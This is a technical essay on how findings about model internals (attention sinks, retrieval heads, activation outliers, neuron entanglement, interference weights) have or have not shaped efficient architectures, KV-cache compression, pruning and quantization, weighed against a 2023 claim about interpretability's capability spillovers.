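The design is now used in models much larger than H3. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. According to *Kimi K3*, a technical guide from the developers of SGLang, which is software for running language models, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and the other 24 use full attention. If every layer used full attention, the cache for a million-token text would take up about 105 gigabytes on each GPU. The hybrid needs about 27,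 plus a small fixed amount for the linear layers. The guide explains the choice by this saving and doesn't mention recall tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in its analysis of K3, describes poor long-range recall as the usual weakness of linear attention, so people still explain these designs partly by the problem that Fu and colleagues tried to solve in 2022.

In 2023, the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* considered it unlikely that architectures like H3 would become the state of the art. That prediction looks dated now that Kimi K3, a very large model, uses attention-free layers for three quarters of its depth. Chan made the narrower claim that no advance inspired by interpretability had reached leading models, and the parts that make K3 work have other origins. Linear attention and the delta rule are older than Anthropic's paper, and the hybrid idea is older than H3.

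Interpretability's contribution to K3 was a way of testing layers for associative recall, which reached its designers through H3, Hyena and *Zoology*. Moonshot used it to compare layers before building larger models. A good test can prevent expensive mistakes, but nobody has measured how many this one prevented. Without it, Moonshot's ordinary language and long-text evaluations would probably still have exposed a layer that couldn't retrieve information. Chan's verdict is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but not refuted.

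### Smearing tokens

Current models include close analogues of the smeared keys from Anthropic's experiment. In *Kimi Linear*, each linear layer first passes its queries, keys and values through a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few tokens before it. When Moonshot removed these convolutions from a small model, validation perplexity rose from 5.65 to 5.70. Using seven linear layers for each attention layer instead of three raised it by the same amount. SGLang's diagram of Kimi K3 still includes the convolutions.

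Anthropic's experiment gives a good explanation of why such a small component helps. A transformer normally needs one attention layer to record what came before each token and another to use that information. With smearing, the first layer can use it, and no head has to attend to the previous position.

Previous-token heads offer a good explanation of why short convolutions help, but that isn't evidence that research on these heads influenced Moonshot's design. Moonshot says only that short convolutions capture local dependencies and that many recent architectures use them. The research could have influenced Moonshot through H3, whose shift SSM is in effect a short convolution over recent tokens. But short convolutions are among the oldest parts of neural networks, and anyone who suspected that neighbouring words matter could have tried one. Olsson and colleagues also used smearing to test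 a hypothesis about in-context learning and didn't propose it as a way to build better models.

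## Attention patterns and the memory cost of long texts

Hybrid models such as Kimi K3 save memory by replacing most of their attention layers. Some researchers have instead kept ordinary attention and looked for parts of the KV cache that a model can do without. Two findings guided much of this work. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, and only a few heads retrieve facts from far back.

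### How large the cache gets

For every token, each attention layer stores one key and one value per key-value head. The size of the cache in bytes is therefore

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each of them contains. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A text of 131,072 tokens takes up 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's own weights at the same precision, and a text of about a million tokens takes up 128 GiB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. All users of a model can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. The model also reads the cache again for every token it writes, so a large cache makes it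 slower.

Engineers can reduce any factor in the formula. Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention. Without it, the model's 32 heads would need 64 GiB for the same text. Quantization reduces the bytes per number. Findings about attention patterns mostly help reduce the number of tokens stored, by showing which ones can safely be dropped from a head's cache.

### Attention sinks

The simplest way to store fewer tokens is to keep a window of recent ones and delete the rest, but this makes many models very bad at predicting text, beyond the effect of forgetting what was deleted. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

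The cause is softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights. If x₁ to x_N are the scores for N tokens, the weight on token j is

aⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N))

These weights always sum to one. A head that looks for an opening bracket in a text without brackets still has to put its weight somewhere, and whatever it attends to ends up in the residual stream. In training, models learn to put the unneeded weight on a token that carries little information, which Xiao and colleagues named an attention sink. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Its content hardly matters, since replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60.

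If the first token contributes 9 to the softmax denominator and all the others together contribute 1, the others share 10 percent of the attention weight. If an engineer deletes the first token, the others share 100 percent, and the head adds ten times as much of their content to the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer after the first two attended heavily to the first token, so this error occurs throughout the model.

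StreamingLLM, the method of Xiao and colleagues, permanently keeps a few initial tokens in the cache and requires no retraining. It also numbers tokens by their place in the cache instead of in the text, so positions never exceed the range used in training. The table shows perplexity with different numbers of initial tokens, using a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama and 2,048 for the other models.

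| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

With four initial tokens kept in the cache, the models stayed stable over texts of 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only other approach with acceptable quality, which recomputes the whole window every time. But a model can't use anything that has left its cache, so a chatbot running on StreamingLLM could talk all day without breaking down while losing the earlier parts of the conversation.

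### A learned sink in gpt-oss

Designers can give a model a dedicated place to put unneeded attention. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and it then needed only that token as a sink. They also tried Evan Miller's proposal, from his 2023 essay *Attention is off by one*, to add 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's weights could sum to less than one. That change helped less, and the model still relied on its first few tokens.

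OpenAI used a learned version of Miller's idea in gpt-oss, the two open models it released in August 2025. The weight on token j becomes

aⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / (exp(s) + exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N))

where s is a number that each head learns in training. Miller's version is the case s = 0. When s is much larger than all the scores, the weights are close to zero and the head adds almost nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's essay and the StreamingLLM paper for this component.

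The learned term suits these models because half of their attention layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In those layers, the first token of a long text falls outside the window and can't act as a sink. By the formula above, the windows also reduce the larger model's cache for 131,072 tokens from 9 GiB to about 4.5 GiB, at 2 bytes per number.

OpenAI does not report how much the learned term contributes, but the Chinese company Xiaomi does in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Its researchers trained versions of a model with 32 billion parameters and tested them on knowledge, reasoning and maths.

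| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

Without the learned sink, the windowed model was somewhat worse than full attention on most of the five tests, but it didn't collapse as Llama-2 had, presumably because it could adapt to the windows throughout training. With the sink, it beat full attention on all five. Xiaomi credits OpenAI for the design and used it in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Windows in 39 of its 48 layers make its cache for long texts nearly six times smaller.

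*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on another new model, found that replacing three of every four full-attention layers with windowed ones lowered performance, even with the same learned sink. Giving the windowed layers more key-value heads brought performance close to that of full attention again. The sink therefore reduces the loss from windowed attention but may not eliminate it on its own.

### Gated attention

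Alibaba's Qwen team found another way to let a head do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's vector as it enters the layer, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 removes that part of the output.

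This is closely related to the learned sink in gpt-oss. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a short proof that adding exp(s) to the denominator has exactly the same effect as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a gate. If Z is the sum of exp(x₁) to exp(x_N), the gate is

Z / (Z + exp(s)) = σ(ln Z − s)

In gpt-oss, the gate depends on how well the head's query matches the keys, while in Qwen's design the model uses the current token to compute the gate separately.

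Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. The main experiments used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate gate for each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
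| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The separate gates almost eliminated the attention sink and produced the best model. They added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gates also made training more stable and slowed the model by less than 2 percent.

The other rows of the table don't support the conclusion that the model improved because the sink had gone. The shared gate left 30 percent of attention on the first token but still produced 85 percent of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that can't close left the sink almost intact and produced nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between two matrix multiplications, and to its filtering of content irrelevant to the current token.

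Removing sinks may matter more when developers extend a model beyond the length it was trained on. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the gated and ungated models scored 79.77 and 79.50 at that length on RULER, a test of long-text skills. The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by rescaling how they encode position. At that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. Qiu and colleagues suspect that ungated models depend on their sinks to balance attention, and that the sinks adapt badly to the rescaling, but they have no rigorous explanation.

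They credit Xiao and colleagues with identifying sinks, but their own work started from gates, a standard part of neural networks. They had noticed that a gate in someone else's design helped even without the expert-selection system it belonged to. The sink was mainly something they measured afterwards. The closest earlier work they name, from 2023, used gates to make models easier to quantize.

The gate has since been used in much larger models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that Kimi K3's full-attention layers include it. They also note that sinks in gated models have been measured only up to 128,000 tokens, while K3 accepts a million. Gating didn't reproduce its published effect in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large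 models.

None of these designers had a detailed account of how a sink forms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's processing of position, and the structure of the key weights. Disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves the sink. Sinks also appear in models built differently, so there is probably no single mechanism. The designers used the much simpler finding that heads need a way to do nothing, which anyone could have discovered by plotting attention weights.

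### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM treats all heads alike, but some need the old tokens. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads with a standard test in which a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. For example, the sentence might say that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco.

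As the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if it attends most to that same token in the hidden sentence. Its retrieval score is

tokens it copied from the hidden sentence / tokens in the hidden sentence

averaged over about 600 tests. In each of the models from four families, only about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Long-context training and chat training left largely the same heads in charge.

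Ablation showed that the models depend on their retrieval heads. Switching off the top 50, about 5 percent of all heads, brought every model's score on the test below 50, while switching off random heads did much less damage. The ablated models still wrote fluently but made up answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. The models sometimes made up answers without ablation too, and in those cases the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, which serves as an attention sink. A safety team could try to use this pattern as a warning sign of hallucination. Wu and colleagues hope their work will help reduce hallucinations and compress the KV cache.

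### DuoAttention

Two of those researchers, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, soon helped turn the finding into a memory-saving method, *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024). It keeps a full cache for retrieval heads and, as in StreamingLLM, caches only the sink tokens and the most recent tokens for all other heads.

They don't choose heads by retrieval score. For each key-value head, they mix two versions of its output,

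α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to sinks and recent tokens

and train only the mixing weights α, leaving the model itself unchanged. Llama 3 8B has just 256 of them. The training texts are long passages containing ten hidden 32-word sequences that the model must recall. One part of the loss penalises any change in the model's final activations on those sequences, and another pushes every α towards zero. After a few hours on eight GPUs, heads with a high α keep the full cache.

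This selects far more than 5 percent of heads. The researchers kept 25 percent in Llama-2-7B, and 50 percent in Llama 3 8B, where heads share their keys and values in groups of four. They count a head as a retrieval head if restricting it changes the model's output, whether or not it visibly copies anything. In their tests, this worked much better than choosing heads by their attention patterns. The idea that there are two kinds of heads came from interpretability research, but the researchers used ordinary optimisation to sort them.

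For the 131,072-token text in the earlier example, keeping the full cache for only half the heads reduces it from 16 GiB to about 8 GiB. The other half need only about 20 MiB to store 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones. Measured savings in total memory are smaller than those in the cache alone because the weights also use memory. Total memory fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama-2-7B and 1.67 for Llama 3 8B, and the models generated text up to 2.18 and 1.50 times as fast, respectively.

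DuoAttention reduced accuracy only slightly. The long-context version of Llama 3 8B could still find hidden sentences in texts of about a million tokens. On short tests with Llama 3 70B, Xiao and colleagues compared DuoAttention with other methods that keep half the cache, including H2O and TOVA, which discard tokens that seem unimportant to recent queries.

| Method | MMLU (knowledge) | MBPP (coding) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
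|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 79.38% | 47.85% | 8.93 |
| DuoAttention | 79.35% | 47.09% | 9.14 |
| TOVA | 79.15% | 36.09% | 7.96 |
| H2O | 79.26% | 32.12% | 7.16 |
| StreamingLLM | 77.46% | 5.57% | 5.41 |

Adding quantization made it possible to fit 3.3 million tokens of context for Llama 3 8B on one 80 GB GPU, 6.4 times as many as without either method. Much of the increase comes from storing the cache in 4 bits per number instead of 16.

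### Results on newer models

Later researchers still treat some heads differently from others, but they choose them in new ways. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) warns that many papers on cache compression test their methods in favourable settings, which can hide high peak memory or lost performance. Its method, PruLong, uses end-to-end training to choose the heads. PruLong needed a 12 percent smaller cache than earlier methods when the measure of cache size also included how long each entry stays in memory.

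Models that reason at length seem to depend on other heads. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the heads whose full cache matters most for correct reasoning. These differed from the retrieval heads, and giving them priority reduced the cache by 20 to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. An engineer who protected only the heads that Wu and colleagues' test identifies could therefore damage a reasoning model without noticing.

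Retrieval heads can also help make a model more capable. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had models answer ordinary chat prompts twice, once normally and once with their retrieval heads ablated, and then trained them to prefer the normal answers. On long-text tasks of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.40 to 48.68, compared with 47.04 when randomly chosen heads were ablated instead. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62, but ablating random heads worked slightly better at that length, with a score of 45.86. Ma and Okazaki think Llama gained more because its retrieval ability is concentrated in fewer heads.

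The largest memory savings now come from changing the model's design before training. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models to merge the stored entries of neighbouring tokens, and at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. DuoAttention at best halves the cache of a model with grouped-query attention. Engineers could in principle combine the two approaches, but sorting heads saves less memory when the cache is already smaller.

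### Who made these discoveries

Most of this work doesn't count as a capability externality, because the researchers set out to make models more efficient or better. The StreamingLLM team, from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations and examined attention patterns to find out why a memory-saving method failed. Miller's proposal was a response to problems with quantization, and the Qwen team wanted a better attention layer.

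Retrieval heads have a closer link to safety research. Wu and colleagues say they were inspired by Anthropic's work on induction heads and by CopyNet, a copying mechanism that predates transformers. But an earlier compression method, FastGen, sorted heads by their attention patterns and gave each kind its own rule for discarding tokens. Something like DuoAttention would therefore probably have appeared without the research on induction heads.

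These cases still bear on Lawrence Chan's 2023 claim that he knew of no interpretability-inspired advance in leading models. OpenAI has since credited a finding about attention heads for a component of gpt-oss, and Xiaomi measured a clear benefit from the same component before using it in a much larger model. If studying attention patterns counts as interpretability no matter who does it, this is a better counterexample to Chan's claim than H3. However, it is weak evidence about spillovers from safety research, because engineers could have learned of the finding from several lines of work, none of which involved a safety team. Quantization researchers had already seen heads give surplus attention to uninformative tokens, and researchers working on image models described similar tokens in 2023.

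## Pruning and compressing trained models

A model's weights take up the same amount of memory however long the text is, while the KV cache grows with the text. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. Engineers can shrink such a model by removing parts of it (pruning), by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization), or by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). The most successful methods so far have mainly used the sizes of weights and activations, with little knowledge of what any part means, although knowing what each part does ought to help engineers decide what to remove.

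### From magnitude pruning to Wanda

Magnitude pruning, the standard simple method, sets a network's smallest weights to zero. It works well on many older networks, especially if engineers retrain the network afterwards. Retraining a large language model is expensive, and without it magnitude pruning badly damages the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used magnitude pruning to remove half the weights of Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60 to 47 percent.

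Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs. What a weight adds to a neuron is the weight times its input, so a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Sun and colleagues' own method, Wanda, gives the weight from input j to output i the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j over some sample text: the square root of the sum of its squared values.

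Suppose a neuron has two inputs and the sample is four tokens long. The first input is 30 on every token and has a weight of 0.1. The second is 1 on every token and has a weight of 0.5. The input norms are √(4 × 30²) = 60 and √(4 × 1²) = 2, so the Wanda scores are 0.1 × 60 = 6 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight because it is smaller, which changes the neuron's sum by 3 on every token. Wanda removes the second because its score is lower, which changes the sum by only 0.5.

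To remove half the weights, Wanda ranks the weights leading into each output and sets the lower half to zero. It works through the model layer by layer, using 128 sample texts, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT, the best earlier method, adjusts them to compensate for the missing ones.

Matrix multiplication is hard to speed up when the zeros are scattered anywhere in the matrix. NVIDIA's chips can speed it up if at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero, so Sun and colleagues also tested this pattern. The table shows average accuracy in percent for LLaMA models with half their weights removed.

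| Method | Position of zeros | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | | 59.99 | 62.59 | 65.38 | 66.97 |
| Magnitude | Anywhere | 46.94 | 47.61 | 53.83 | 62.74 |
| SparseGPT | Anywhere | 54.94 | 58.61 | 63.09 | 66.30 |
| Wanda | Anywhere | 54.21 | 59.33 | 63.60 | 66.67 |
| Magnitude | Two in every four | 44.73 | 48.00 | 53.16 | 61.28 |
| SparseGPT | Two in every four | 50.60 | 53.22 | 58.91 | 62.57 |
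| Wanda | Two in every four | 48.53 | 52.30 | 59.21 | 62.84 |

Wanda is far better than magnitude pruning and about as good as SparseGPT, whose scores can take 300 times as long to compute. But engineers can also use a smaller model instead. With half its weights pruned, the 30B model still has somewhat more nonzero weights than the full 13B model. It beats the 13B model by one point when the zeros can go anywhere, which is harder to speed up, but loses by more than three points when the zeros follow a pattern that chips can exploit. The half-pruned 65B model compares with the full 30B model in the same way.

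### A few very large activations

Sun and colleagues credit their idea to a discovery from research on quantization. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) investigated why storing numbers in 8 bits worked for small language models but failed for large ones. They traced the failure to a few dimensions in the models' activations whose values were up to 20 times as large as the rest. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers appeared in every layer, and a single text could produce 150,000 of them, all in the same six dimensions.

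Setting these dimensions to zero raised the models' perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by only about 0.1 percent.

Outliers make ordinary 8-bit quantization much less accurate. The usual method multiplies every number by 127 divided by the largest absolute value, then rounds to whole numbers. If the largest absolute value is 1, the rounding steps are 1/127, or about 0.008. A single outlier of 30 increases the steps to 30/127, or about 0.24, which leaves only nine possible values between −1 and 1. Giving each token its own scale doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every token has outliers.

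Dettmers and colleagues handled the outlier dimensions separately. Their method multiplies any dimension containing a value of 6 or more in 16 bits and everything else, more than 99.9 percent of the values, in 8 bits. For a model with 13 billion parameters, plain 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while their method left it unchanged. The method nearly halved the memory that the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM needed. It roughly doubled the speed of the largest matrix multiplications, but could slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

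This is a clear case of a finding about a model's internals making the model more efficient to run. The researchers studied those internals to explain a failure, then used the explanation to decide what to change. They needed to know only that the six dimensions were few, large and always in the same place, not what they represented. Like the work on attention sinks, this work isn't a capability externality.

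The discovery contributed less to Wanda. SparseGPT already took the inputs into account, with the score

|Wᵢⱼ|² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where X holds the inputs for all the sample tokens and λ is a small constant. Sun and colleagues show that if λ is zero and the correlations between inputs are ignored, this becomes (|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖)², which ranks the weights exactly as Wanda does. They also compare Wanda to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989. Someone trying to make SparseGPT cheaper could have found the same formula without hearing of outliers. Part of Wanda's success also comes from ranking weights separately for each output. Sun and colleagues found by experiment that this helps in language models, even with magnitude pruning, but not in image classifiers.

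Quantization is also a strong competitor to pruning. A model with half its 16-bit weights removed needs about 9 bits per original weight on average, 8 to store the remaining values and one to record which weights remain. Dettmers and colleagues' quantization method needs slightly more than 8 bits per weight and lost almost no accuracy in their tests.

### Removing heads, neurons and layers

Engineers can avoid scattered zeros by removing whole heads, neurons or layers, which leaves a smaller model that ordinary chips run efficiently, but they must find parts the model can do without. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed heads or neurons from GPT-2 without retraining it, and compared choosing those with the smallest weights to choosing at random. The table shows perplexity on children's stories, which was 11.54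 for the full model.

| Share removed | Heads, smallest first | Heads, random | Neurons, smallest first | Neurons, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.37 | 140.10 | 74.61 | 102.09 |
| 50% | 41.24 | 140.65 | 262.28 | 300.49 |
| 70% | 83.79 | 538.39 | 18,934 | 1,126 |

Size is a good guide to which attention heads matter, but a poor guide to which neurons do. Removing 70 percent of neurons by size works much worse than removing the same share at random. The comparison isn't quite fair, because random pruning removed the same share of neurons from every layer, while pruning by size could remove nearly all the neurons from some layers.

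Retraining can repair much of the damage from pruning. The *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) project, for example, compressed a Polish language model by combining structured pruning with distillation. The developers of DistilGPT-2, an older model, kept every other layer of GPT-2, without knowing which layers it needed, and trained the smaller model to imitate the full model's predictions. In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured DistilGPT-2's perplexity on the same stories at 17.55, lower than that of any pruned model in the table. If a developer can pay for further training, a crude choice of what to remove can give better results than a more careful choice with no further training.

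Attribution-guided pruning uses explanations more directly, by keeping the parts of a model that receive the most credit for its output on a chosen task. Attribution methods assign this credit, often by using gradients to work backwards from the output. The approach suits a company that needs a model for one narrow job, but it is riskier for a general chatbot, because a part that receives no credit on the chosen examples may be essential for others. Gradients can also improve a pruning score without explaining what any part does. Earlier work improved Wanda's score by adding gradients, and *Wanda++* (2025) builds on this by computing them for one region of the network at a time.

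### Neurons that are hard to prune

One attempt to base pruning on an interpretability idea starts from superposition. If some neurons handle many overlapping concepts, they may need more of their weights than others do. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) call a neuron entangled if it has to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They found that over many texts, the outputs of most neurons form roughly a bell curve, while those of a few entangled neurons have an irregular shape. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into another, to measure how far each neuron's outputs were from a bell curve.

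The researchers tested this in Llama 3 8B by pruning only 3 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer. Pruning the most entangled neurons did far more damage than pruning random ones, and more than pruning those with the largest average weights. The model's performance collapsed when at least 95 percent of the entangled neurons' weights were removed, but it kept most of its abilities when the same was done to random neurons.

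An engineer could use this finding by leaving the entangled neurons intact and pruning the others a little harder. Sawmya and colleagues tried this, but it didn't seem to solve the problem. Knowing which parts matter most was not enough to make a better pruned model, because sparing some weights meant removing others.

Their next method, Sparse Expansion, tries to make each neuron's job easier:

1. Sort the inputs to each layer into 16 groups of similar inputs.
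2. Make a copy of the layer for each group.
3. Prune each copy with SparseGPT, using only the inputs from its group.
4. When the model runs, send each input to the copy for the nearest group.

Each copy handles a narrower range of inputs, so it needs fewer weights. In Llama-2-7B with 90 percent of weights removed, Sparse Expansion reproduced the output of one ordinary neuron 18 percent better than SparseGPT alone, and that of one entangled neuron 77 percent better. With half the weights removed, it also had better perplexity than magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT at every model size tested, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, its lead grew as more weights were removed.

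But 16 copies with half their weights removed still contain eight times as many weights as the original layer. Sawmya and colleagues think the method is probably impractical unless someone reduces its memory use, and they present it mainly as a way to study entanglement. With that much memory, an engineer could run a much larger model instead. The idea helps explain why pruning fails and may lead to better methods, but it hasn't yet produced a more efficient model.

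### Skipping 92 percent of neuron activations

In Goodfire's work on readable neurons, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2, perplexity would rise by about 6 percent. The result seems to offer a large potential saving.

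The figure leaves out the shared expert, a feed-forward block that every token uses. inneratom-ai explains that Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 percent was enough to hold the loss within the same limit. The share may be smaller in newer models, since Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that neuron use falls as models evolve across many public mixture-of-experts models.

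None of these experiments removed any weights. A neuron that responds to mentions of Colorado barely activates on most texts, but deleting it would make the model's predictions about Colorado worse. The model uses different neurons for different tokens, so it still has to store all of them.

It is also hard to save time by skipping inactive neurons. In this kind of feed-forward layer, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. The model has to use both incoming sets to compute the neuron's activity, so it can skip only the outgoing set. The outgoing weights account for a third of the experts' arithmetic, so skipping 92 percent of them saves at most about 31 percent of the total. A separate predictor could estimate which neurons will be active for each token, but it would add computation and sometimes be wrong.

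GPUs also process many tokens together. Suppose 32 tokens reach the same expert at once and each needs 8 percent of its neurons. If their choices were independent, at least one token would need

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93 percent

of the neurons, and the chip would have to load nearly all the weights anyway. Real choices overlap more than this, but the ones that remain are still scattered, which suits current chips badly. Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of the problem by choosing experts before they compute any neurons, and Schug's single-neuron experts take this furthest, but those models learned to choose in training.

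### Anthropic's interference weights

Pruning might even improve a model if some of its weights are harmful. Anthropic researchers have found such weights, which they call interference weights, in a very small model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) first explored them in an artificial setting. They arise because superposition in the residual stream can strongly connect unrelated features.

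Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied together the matrices along each path through the model to calculate how strongly each token or feature directly affects every other, which gave them about 331 million "virtual weights". The model needs the token "IN" for words such as ACETYLCHOLINE, but one of the strongest connections from "IN" pushes the model to predict "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make predictions worse.

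The researchers measured each virtual weight's "effectiveness", or how much it changes the model's output. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Ranking virtual weights by size worked far worse, because a strong connection may have no effect if its target is never a plausible prediction when the connection is active. Magnitude pruning has a similar weakness.

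Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness, the change in loss when a single virtual weight is removed. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss. They never removed the harmful weights together, so they didn't produce an improved model. The gain from removing them together is uncertain because the effects of many removals don't simply add up. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the total harm from the harmful ones was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from the helpful ones.

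An engineer couldn't easily use the finding to compress a model. Each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, and changing those matrices to remove one connection would change many others. Storing the virtual weights separately would avoid this problem, but after pruning 70 percent of them, about 99 million would remain, which is 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1 percent would reduce the count to roughly the original model's size, but pruning that far made the model much worse.

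This research has so far drawn more from pruning than it has contributed to it. Turner and colleagues say their effectiveness score descends directly from Optimal Brain Damage and its successor, which estimate how much the loss would rise if a given weight were removed. Engineers developed the idea to make networks smaller, and interpretability researchers now use it to decide which connections are worth explaining.

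### What compression damages

Interpretability has been more useful for showing how compression changes a model. Developers usually judge a compressed model by its perplexity and benchmark scores, which can miss changes in particular skills. Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied how pruning affects a skill that researchers have traced through GPT-2 in detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The known circuit for this skill has 26 attention heads, including some that copy the right name to the output. The unpruned model got 94.8 percent of such sentences right.

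Removing half the heads, smallest first, eliminated the heads that produce the answer, and accuracy fell to 45.7 percent, close to guessing. Removing 30 percent of the neurons left all 26 heads in place but reduced accuracy to 17.7 percent, because the heads now copied the wrong name. One head put 65 percent of its attention on the wrong name and 5 percent on the right one. With fewer neurons, the residual stream no longer carried the information the heads use to distinguish the names. It isn't clear exactly why, since the study's methods section describes removing the neurons with the smallest weights, but its explanation of the damage refers to losing the largest.

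Faumi and Sumanathilaka emphasise that this model had better perplexity than one with random heads removed, but did worse on the names task. This shows that perplexity can rank models misleadingly, but nobody would have released either one. Perplexity had risen from 11.54 to 74.61, and testing the model on names would have revealed the problem. The circuit analysis went further by locating the fault in what the neurons passed to the copying heads, which themselves still worked.

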